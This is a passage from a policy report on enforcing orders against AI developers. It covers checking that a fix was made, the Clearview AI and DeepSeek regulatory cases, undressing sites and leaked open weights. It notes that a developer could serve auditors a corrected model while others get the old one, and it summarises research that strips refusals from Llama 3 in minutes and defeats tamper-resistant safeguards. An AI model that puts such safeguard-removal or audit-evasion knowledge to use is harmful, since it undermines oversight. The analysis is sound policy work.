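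Requiring a developer to filter the training data of an existing model means making it pay to retrain the model from scratch, which is nearly as harsh as ordering it to delete the model. An authority will usually get more by requiring filtered data for the next model and a classifier on the current one in the meantime. Neither measure affects copies of weights that have already been released, because nobody can recall them.

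### Checking that the developer made the change

The table's ratings for records, secure hardware and cryptography follow two surveys, *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* (Ansari, 2026) and *Beyond Training* (Ansari, 2026).

| Check | Readiness in 2026 | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Repeated tests | Usable now | Testers miss rare failures, and the developer may recognise them |
| Records and site inspections | Usable now | The developer writes many of the records |
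| Identifying a model from its answers | Usable for large differences | Unreliable against small or deliberate ones |
| Signed proof from secure hardware | Two to three years | Developers have to build it into their services |
| Cryptographic proof of each answer | Five to ten years | Enormous computing cost |
| Proof of how a model was trained | Needs research | No efficient method at frontier scale |
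| Tamper-resistant counters on chips | Needs research | Up to four years to develop and four more to spread |

The simplest check is to repeat the test that revealed the fault, using questions the developer has not seen. If an order allows a failure rate of 1%, 300 random tests without a failure give about 95% confidence that the developer has met it. The authority should also include harmless requests, to see whether the fix makes the system less useful to ordinary users.

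Testing is unreliable if the developer knows who is asking, because the developer can serve the authority a corrected model and everyone else the old one. Ristea and Mavroudis (2026), in *Referential Security as a New Paradigm for AI Evaluations*, advise testers to look like ordinary customers by spreading their questions over many accounts, locations and patterns of use.

Records can show what tests can't, such as whether a classifier runs on all traffic or only on the public website. Inspectors can ask for the classifier's settings, the dates each version went live and the developer's own test results. *Beyond Training* rates such test reports as usable now, but adds that none of the cloud services it examined signs them cryptographically, so the reader has to trust the company that wrote them. Records from outside the developer help verify expensive corrections. A company that claims to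 have retrained a frontier model from scratch should have cloud bills or power records showing many millions of chip-hours, which would be hard to fake if it had only added a filter.

### Is the tested model the one in use?

Even an honest developer may be unable to say easily which version of a model was involved, because the model's public name can stay the same while the company changes its weights, instructions, classifiers or hardware. Ristea and Mavroudis say it is still unclear which version of Grok produced the sexualised images and which one xAI released as the remedy. That makes it hard for a regulator to connect the remedy to the fault.

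They also tested an identifier that OpenAI attaches to some answers to indicate which configuration produced them. Between 11 March and 10 May 2026, they collected 69,600 observations by sending the same request with the same settings to six model names. Each name returned between 37 and 223 different identifiers, and the most common one never accounted for more than 18.8% of a model's answers. Four of the names referred to dated versions that are supposed to stay fixed. A new identifier doesn't prove that the model's behaviour changed, since it may reflect a different server or a software update. But an auditor can't use the identifier to show that the behaviour stayed the same, and OpenAI is phasing it out.

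Outsiders can instead compare a service's answers with those of a known model. *One Token Is Enough* (2026) cites a study by Gao and colleagues in which 11 of 31 commercial services offering Meta's Llama models gave answers that did not statistically match the original weights. Some of these companies may have compressed the model to save money rather than swapped it for another. With the method in *API-TAIL* (2026), an auditor who has the weights can look for a swap using only the text of the answers. A swap is hardest to detect when it affects only a small share of requests. An authority could order a developer that doesn't publish its weights to provide them for this check, but the authority would then have to protect them from theft.

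Secure hardware could give a firmer answer:

1. The authority tests a version of the system and records a cryptographic hash, a short code calculated from its weights and settings. Any change to them produces a different code.
2. The developer runs that version inside a protected area of the chip, which measures what it has loaded.
3. The hardware signs each answer with a key tied to that measurement.
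4. The authority buys answers through ordinary accounts and checks that the signatures match the version it tested.

The signature proves which version answered, but not that the version is safe. Every update, even a harmless one, would break the match, so the authority would need a quick way to approve small changes. *Beyond Training* finds that the parts exist, but none of the four big vendors it examined offers signed answers of this kind through its ordinary service. Ansari attributes this to the vendors' product decisions, not missing technology, so an order or a large customer could speed up adoption. Proving what happened during training is harder, because a frontier run uses thousands of chips and the hardware survey found that protected areas did not yet work across several chips.

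A zero-knowledge proof would let a developer show that a particular model produced an answer without revealing the model's weights. According to *Committed SAE-Feature Traces for Audited-Session Substitution Detection in Hosted LLMs* (2026), such a proof takes 1,000 to 10,000 times as much computation as the answer itself. If an answer takes five seconds to compute, the proof would take between 83 minutes and 14 hours on the same hardware. Because full proofs take so much computation, *Show Me You Comply... Without Showing Me Anything* (2025) recommends them for occasional audits on demand.

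Checking a random part of the work takes less computation than checking all of it. *Trusting What You Cannot See* (2026) describes a scheme in which the company stores hashes of the model's intermediate calculations. A checker then picks one block of the calculation and repeats it inside secure hardware. If the company used a different model, the results will not match. The Committed SAE-Feature scheme, in which the company commits to a record of the model's internal activity, adds only about 2–3% to running time. Both are research designs, and a company would have to install them before an auditor could use them.

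Ansari alone assigned the readiness ratings in *Beyond Training*. A second rater checked seven of the 20, agreeing on five and choosing a more cautious rating for the other two. *Beyond Training* concludes that the methods it rates as currently usable hold up only when the company running the system cooperates and its users have low or medium technical ability. It found no method adequate against a state that has strong technical abilities and runs the system itself.

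Until signed answers are available, an authority could order the developer to keep copies of the faulty and corrected versions, give inspectors access to them, and report every later change. If the fault came back, inspectors could run the same questions on both copies and on the public service to see whether the correction had failed or the developer had stopped using it.

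## Developers who are anonymous, abroad or have released their weights

An order to keep copies of a faulty model works only if the authority can find the developer and make it obey. The operators of "undressing" websites, which turn ordinary photos into fake nudes, often hide their names. Clearview AI and DeepSeek are well known, but European regulators have struggled to make either comply. Once a developer has published a model's weights, it can't correct other people's copies even if it wants to.

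### Undressing sites with hidden owners

In August 2024 San Francisco's city attorney, David Chiu, sued the operators of 16 undressing websites. The sites had drawn more than 200 million views in six months, according to SFist (2024). Los Angeles Times' *AI-powered deepfake nude websites are targeted by San Francisco city attorney’s lawsuit* (2024) reports that Chiu's office had yet to identify the owners of many of the sites, so the suit listed five companies, one named person and 50 unnamed people. Jurisdiction was also doubtful, since the sites were based in Estonia, Serbia, the United Kingdom and elsewhere.

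The people who use these tools are much easier to find than their developers. In southern Spain, a juvenile court gave 15 pupils a year's probation over fake nudes of their classmates (Fortune, 2024), but the tool they had used was still online.

The city's lawyers knew that the model behind several of the sites was Stable Diffusion, an open-weight image generator from a well-known company. But the company could do little about the sites. The complaint, quoted by KQED, says that older releases and altered versions "continue to circulate online" after developers add safeguards to new ones. A provenance test would also have pointed to Stable Diffusion without revealing who ran the sites.

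The suit later grew to cover the operators of 22 sites. Mantzarlis (2026), in *San Francisco's city attorney sued the operators of 22 AI nudifiers*, gives Chiu's count as of February 2026:

- The city had served eight defendants and was still trying to serve another.
- Two defendants had settled.
- The city expected default judgments, which a court gives when a defendant doesn't respond, against at least three more.
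- Eleven of the sites that the city first went after had shut down, "at least in California".

The company Briver, one of the two defendants that settled, accepted a permanent ban on running such sites and agreed to pay $100,000, according to MLex's *Websites that make deepfake porn shut down, San Francisco city attorney announces* (2025).

Eleven out of 16 is a good result for a city government, but some of those sites may still be running. An earlier count by the San Francisco City Attorney included both sites that had gone offline and sites that people in California could no longer open. An operator can block Californian visitors and keep the site running everywhere else. Nobody seems to have published a count of how many sites reopened under a new name.

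Far more sites shut down than defendants settled. Daily Journal's *San Francisco secures $100K settlement, injunction in deepfake pornography case* (2025) reports that internet intermediaries helped the city, which may be part of the reason. A hosting company can take down a site without knowing its owner's real name.

In October 2025, a New Jersey teenager sued in federal court over fake nudes that she says classmates made of her with ClothOff, another undressing app. Her suit names a company in the British Virgin Islands and two developers who apparently live in Minsk, according to New Jersey 101.5. But three months later, TechCrunch reported that her lawyers were still working on serving the defendants. If she wins, a court in Belarus is unlikely to help her collect damages. She could still show the judgment to hosts and app stores, which would then find it harder to claim that they didn't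 know what ClothOff was for.

### Clearview AI's unpaid fines

Clearview AI, an American company, sells police forces a search engine for faces. The company says it has copied more than 60 billion photos from the internet. An officer uploads a picture of a stranger and gets back other pictures of the same person, with links to where they appeared.

The EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) applies to foreign companies that monitor the behaviour of people in the EU. Regulators in France, Greece, Italy and the Netherlands found that Clearview had broken it, fined the company almost €100 million in total and ordered it to delete Europeans' data. According to the Austrian privacy group noyb, Clearview ignored these decisions and did not challenge them in court. Solomon's *How A Shady US AI Company Dodged Fines and Defied Regulators* (2025) reports that Clearview had paid none of the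 fines by April 2025, and TRT World's *Austria becomes latest battleground against Clearview AI* reports that they were still unpaid in October.

The regulators that fined Clearview knew its name and New York address and believed their law covered its conduct, but they lacked leverage over the company. Clearview says it has no office and no customers in the EU, so there is nothing to seize and no sales to ban. No treaty requires American courts to collect such fines. When Greece tried to deliver its decision through its consulate in New York, nobody from the company came to receive it.

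Under Becker's formula, larger fines wouldn't help. If the chance of paying is close to zero, p × F stays close to zero whether F is €20 million or €200 million. Greek officials told Solomon that they had imposed the maximum fine for its symbolic weight and did not expect to receive the money.

Clearview also says it is technically unable to comply. Its former chief executive said that nobody can tell from a public photo whether a person is a French citizen, so the company can't delete the data of French residents. If so, Clearview could fully obey a French deletion order only by deleting nearly everything. *Clearview AI spars with UK ICO over facial recognition as monitoring* (Burt, 2026) reports a similar argument from the company, that a British deletion order could end its business. But Clearview told Hamburg's data regulator that it had deleted certain data, so it can evidently remove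 some records. It could presumably do the same for anyone who sends in a photo for it to match.

Britain is the only one of these countries where Clearview has fought in court. The British data regulator fined it more than £7.5 million in May 2022. A tribunal held in 2023 that the regulator had no jurisdiction, but a higher tribunal largely reversed that ruling in October 2025. *Clearview AI faces Court of Appeal test of 7.5m pound UK fine* (Rijo, 2026) reports that the Court of Appeal heard the case from 19 to 21 October 2026. There was no sign of a judgment by early December. If the regulator wins, it will have established its jurisdiction but may have the same trouble collecting the fine as the Greeks.

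American courts have had more success against Clearview. In 2022 the company settled a case in Illinois by agreeing never to sell access to its face database to most private companies anywhere in the United States. In March 2025 a federal judge approved another settlement, which gives people in the database a 23% stake in the company. Clearview's identity was as well known in Greece as in Illinois, but an Illinois court could enforce its orders against the company.

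European regulators have looked for other ways to put pressure on Clearview. The Dutch regulator warned organisations in the Netherlands that they could face large penalties for using Clearview, and is investigating whether the company's directors are personally liable. In October 2025 noyb filed a criminal complaint in Austria. If prosecutors take it up, Clearview's executives could be arrested when they travel to Europe. The unpaid fines also make it more expensive for Clearview to enter the EU market later, as CPO Magazine points out, but this matters only if Clearview wants to enter.

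### DeepSeek and two Italian regulators

Clearview can ignore European regulators because it sells nothing in Europe. DeepSeek's chatbot had European users, but Italy's data regulator, the Garante, had little more success with DeepSeek than regulators had with Clearview.

The Garante wrote to DeepSeek on 28 January 2025 to ask what personal data it collected and whether it stored the data in China. The company replied the next day that it did not operate in Italy, that it had removed its app from Italian app stores, and that EU law did not apply to it. On 30 January the Garante (2025) called the answer "entirely unsatisfactory" and ordered DeepSeek to stop processing Italian users' data.

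DeepSeek's app was gone from the stores, but people who already had it could keep using it, and the website still worked. Longo explains in *Deepseek, here's how the Privacy Guarantor wants to block it (for real)* that the Garante had no legal power to make internet providers block the site. Italian law allows such orders for illegal betting and pirated football matches, but not for breaches of privacy. The Garante wrote to an association of providers anyway. The providers said they were open to dialogue but did not block the site.

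*DeepSeek One Year Later* (Christakis and Raj, 2026) reports that the order was still in force a year later. Another Italian authority, which handles competition and consumer protection, opened a case in June 2025 because DeepSeek did not properly warn Italians about hallucinations, which are false statements that a model presents as fact. It closed the case that December without finding an infringement, in return for binding commitments from the company.

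According to GALA, a network of advertising lawyers, DeepSeek promised a permanent warning in Italian below the chat box, extra warnings on medical, legal and financial questions, terms of service in Italian, and technical work to reduce hallucinations. GALA says the company had 90 days to do this, while The Next Web's *Italy’s antitrust authority closes probes into DeepSeek, Mistral, and Nova AI* says 120. In April 2026 the Italian Competition Authority (2026) reported that the warnings were in place.

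The competition authority asked for much less than the Garante, whose order DeepSeek could have obeyed only by ceasing to serve Italians. DeepSeek could provide a banner and a translation with little effort and without admitting to anything. Its most ambitious promise, to reduce hallucinations, appears to have no numerical target, so it would be hard to prove that DeepSeek had broken it. The Garante's earlier ban may also have helped the competition authority. Two weeks after that order, DeepSeek added a section on European law to its privacy policy, so by June it was no longer acting as if that law did not apply to it.

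DeepSeek has promised one Italian authority that it will label its service properly for Italian users, although another Italian authority has forbidden it to process those users' data.

South Korea got more than either. DeepSeek admitted on 31 January 2025 that it had not considered Korean privacy law, and it withdrew its app from Korean stores on 15 February. It stopped sending users' prompts to a company linked to ByteDance, published a privacy policy in Korean, and accepted an order to delete the data it had already sent. The app returned on 28 April. Christakis and Raj attribute the difference partly to the Korean regulator's record of tough enforcement and partly to DeepSeek's commercial interest in the market. They add that DeepSeek had fewer than 200 employees and was dealing with a dozen regulators at once, so some of its failures in Europe may have come from overload.

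The Berlin Commissioner for Data Protection (2025) asked DeepSeek on 6 May 2025 to withdraw its app from Germany or comply with EU rules. When DeepSeek did neither, the commissioner reported the app to Apple and Google as illegal content. Such a report does not oblige a store to act. Google said it did not intend to remove the app, and Apple stayed silent, according to Pulse-Z's *Berlin pushes back*.

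The stores may have had a decent legal reason not to remove DeepSeek. The Berlin regulator said that DeepSeek had unlawfully transferred data to China, but Christakis and Raj argue that the EU's transfer rules do not apply when a foreign company collects data directly from its users. DeepSeek would still have to obey other parts of the GDPR, including those on security and transparency. A regulator that relies on private companies to enforce its view of the law needs a case that their lawyers can't easily rebut.

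DeepSeek's worldwide downloads rose by 960% in the nine months after it released R1. Its share stayed low in the West, but it also had to compete with ChatGPT there, so regulators' actions can explain only part of the low share.

### Representatives in the EU

Article 27 of the GDPR is meant to prevent what happened at the Greek consulate. It requires most foreign companies that serve or monitor people in the EU to appoint a representative there, who receives letters from regulators and users. Companies that don't can be fined up to €10 million or 2% of worldwide turnover, according to Prighter, a company in Vienna that sells representation services.

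Clearview never appointed an EU representative. DeepSeek did so only after the Greek regulator ordered it to on 21 May 2025. Appointing a representative costs little, so DeepSeek complied quickly. It named Prighter a week later, and the regulator closed its investigation the next day, according to Digital Policy Alert's *Hellenic Data Protection Authority closed investigation into DeepSeek Artificial Intelligence application*.

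The AI Act has a similar duty for general-purpose models. Before a developer outside the EU puts such a model on the European market, it must give someone in the EU a written mandate to act as its authorised representative. The representative:

- checks that the developer has drawn up the required technical documents;
- keeps a copy for ten years;
- gives the AI Office the information it asks for;
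- resigns if it believes the developer is breaking the law, and tells the AI Office why.

The last duty could alert the AI Office to a problem that the developer would rather not disclose. But a representative only knows what the developer shows it, and a firm that charges a modest annual fee is unlikely to investigate thoroughly.

If a developer appoints no representative, its model does not automatically become unavailable. The Commission can fine the developer, though the fine is difficult to collect, or ask it to restrict or withdraw the model. Neither measure deters a company that wants nothing from Europe. The duty to appoint a representative is more useful against companies that would like European customers but have not thought about European law.

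Free and open-source models are exempt unless they pose systemic risk, so the developer of a smaller open-weight model may have no representative in the EU, even if thousands of Europeans run copies of it.

### Weights that nobody can recall

In February 2023 Meta let researchers request access to the weights of its language model, LLaMA. Within about a week somebody had posted them on an internet forum. Meta sent takedown notices to sites that hosted copies, but people continued to share the files directly with each other. Meta could not get the weights back, even though it knew exactly what had leaked and copyright law supported its claims.

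A government can punish a developer for releasing weights unlawfully, and the threat may deter the next release. It can also order the developer and hosts to delete their copies. But if people have downloaded a model 100,000 times, then even if the authorities destroyed 99% of the copies, 1,000 would remain, and any one of them could be copied again. The developer has no technical means of controlling those copies, however much leverage the government has over it.

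Altered versions of a model appear almost immediately after its developer releases the weights. In *Badllama 3*, Dmitrii Volkov (2024) used a single chip to remove the trained refusals from Meta's Llama 3, which took one minute for the 8-billion-weight version and 30 minutes for the 70-billion-weight version. At the $2 per chip-hour assumed earlier, the larger job costs about a dollar.

Researchers have tried to build safeguards that survive retraining by attackers. *Tamper-Resistant Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs*, by Rishub Tamirisa, Bhrugu Bharathi, Long Phan and colleagues (2024), trains a model against simulated attacks. In each round, the training program copies the model and retrains the copy on dangerous material, as an attacker would. It then adjusts the original weights so that the same attack would work less well, while trying to preserve the model's ordinary abilities. The safeguards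 withstood hundreds of steps of hostile retraining.

In *On Evaluating the Durability of Safeguards for Open-Weight LLMs* (2024), Xiangyu Qi, Boyi Wei, Nicholas Carlini and colleagues showed that small changes to the attack could defeat that method. Sometimes repeating the attack with the training examples in a different random order was enough. Designers can only test a defence against the attacks they think of, but it has to withstand every attack that anyone tries for as long as copies of the model exist.

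The effects of filtering dangerous material out of the training data have lasted longer in tests, as O'Brien and colleagues found over 10,000 steps of retraining. Regulators therefore have to apply any condition on open-weight models before release. They could require filtered data, or tests in which experts retrain the model to see what they can get out of it.

Open weights solve some problems. The Garante's complaint concerned data that DeepSeek collected from Italians and stored in China. An Italian company that runs DeepSeek's model on its own server sends no data to China. India's technology minister similarly suggested that DeepSeek's model could run on Indian servers after security checks. Running the model locally solves this privacy problem, but it doesn't remove any dangerous abilities the model has.

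### How long a constraint on named companies lasts

The research group Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that the best open-weight models were about four months behind the best closed ones. Its earlier estimates were about three months in October 2025 and about a year in late 2024. The methods differed, so the estimates do not show a reliable trend, but all of these gaps are short compared with most legal procedures.

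Suppose a closed model appears on 1 January with a new ability to help with cyberattacks, and the law requires a strong safeguard from the first day. If an open-weight model reaches the same level on 1 May, someone can remove its refusals that afternoon, so the safeguard has kept the ability from attackers for four months. If a regulator instead needs three months to find the problem and issue an order, the order keeps the ability from attackers for only one month. An Illinois audit that reports 15 months after a skipped test would come too late to delay them at all.

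Constraints on named companies are therefore most useful when they apply before release. The Commerce Department sent its letter to Anthropic three days after Fable 5's release, when nearly all of the four months remained, but few authorities will act that quickly.

The four-month gap is an average over general tests. It may be much longer for a particular dangerous skill, especially if open-weight developers filter their data or withhold their strongest models. It could also widen if chip controls slow Chinese developers such as Zhipu, who publish many of the best open models, or if American companies get better at preventing distillation.

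The calculation also applies only to people determined to misuse a model. A teenager in distress who talks to ChatGPT every evening isn't going to download an open-weight model and retrain it. For users like this, safeguards on popular products remain useful for as long as they keep using those products.

### Relocation and state-run development

A company that dislikes its regulator may move, which requires little more than some paperwork for a website with a small staff. PimEyes, another face search engine, started in Poland. Solomon reports that it is now believed to be registered in Belize and, like Clearview, claims to be beyond the reach of EU enforcement.

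A frontier developer would have to move a great deal more, since it needs data centres full of chips, the electricity to run them and specialised staff who may not want to emigrate. If it moved only its headquarters to a friendlier country, the old country could still act against its data centres. It would also have to keep obeying the rules of the places where it sells. The AI Act and New York's law apply to developers who offer models in the EU and New York, wherever their head office is. Relocation mainly protects a developer from rules that depend on where it trains its models or keeps them for internal use.

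If a government develops the model itself, there may be nobody to serve papers on. Courts in one country generally will not judge the official acts of another, a rule called state immunity. In the government's own country, the agency that should issue the corrective order may report to the minister who wants the model.

Clearview argues in its London case that British data law does not cover its processing because it works for foreign police and security agencies. Privacy International, a campaign group that joined the case, replies that immunity belongs to states and does not pass to private companies that work for them. If the court sided with Clearview, an AI developer might be able to put part of its work out of the law's reach by signing a contract with a foreign intelligence service. A regulator could then do very little, though chip suppliers and diplomats could still put pressure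 on the developer.

### What indictments of foreign hackers achieved

American prosecutors have long dealt with people they can identify but not arrest. In May 2014 they charged five Chinese army officers with hacking American companies and published the men's names and photographs. There is no public sign that any of them has ever been in American custody.

Some accused hackers are arrested, usually because they live in or travel to a country that cooperates with the United States. In 2017 prosecutors charged four men over a huge theft of Yahoo account data. Three were in Russia and stayed out of reach. Police arrested the fourth, Karim Baratov, in Canada, where he lived, and he was later sentenced to five years in an American prison. In July 2025 Italian police arrested a Chinese man in Milan whom the United States accused of stealing COVID-19 research for the Chinese state. noyb's criminal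 complaint against Clearview's managers relies on a similar risk of arrest abroad.

The 2014 charges may have had a wider effect. In September 2015 the American and Chinese presidents agreed that neither government would knowingly support the theft of trade secrets for commercial gain. The security company FireEye found in *Redline Drawn* (2016) that break-ins by suspected Chinese groups had been falling since mid-2014, soon after the indictment and more than a year before the agreement. But FireEye also pointed to reforms in the Chinese army and to public exposure of the hacking, and the American government had been threatening sanctions. The charges were at most one of several causes, and Chinese hacking did not stop.

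Indicting an AI developer abroad could make travel risky for them, scare off investors and give diplomats evidence to use. But it wouldn't change the model, and a founder who never leaves a protective country can carry on training.

Authorities can still reach many of these developers through the companies they depend on. ClothOff needs hosting, and Civitai quickly changed its rules when payment companies threatened to leave. The largest open-weight models also need a lot of hardware. A model with a trillion weights, stored at one byte each, fills a terabyte of memory. An H100 chip holds 80 gigabytes, so it takes 13 of them just to load the model. Compressing the weights to half a byte each reduces that to seven. Most criminals would have to rent those chips, and the cloud provider could check who they are and cut them off.

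Enforcing constraints through cloud providers, payment companies or app stores stops working once the restricted ability fits into a model small enough for a laptop. At half a byte per weight, a model with 8 billion weights takes up about four gigabytes, which an ordinary laptop can hold. The laptop's owner can run the model without any of these companies.
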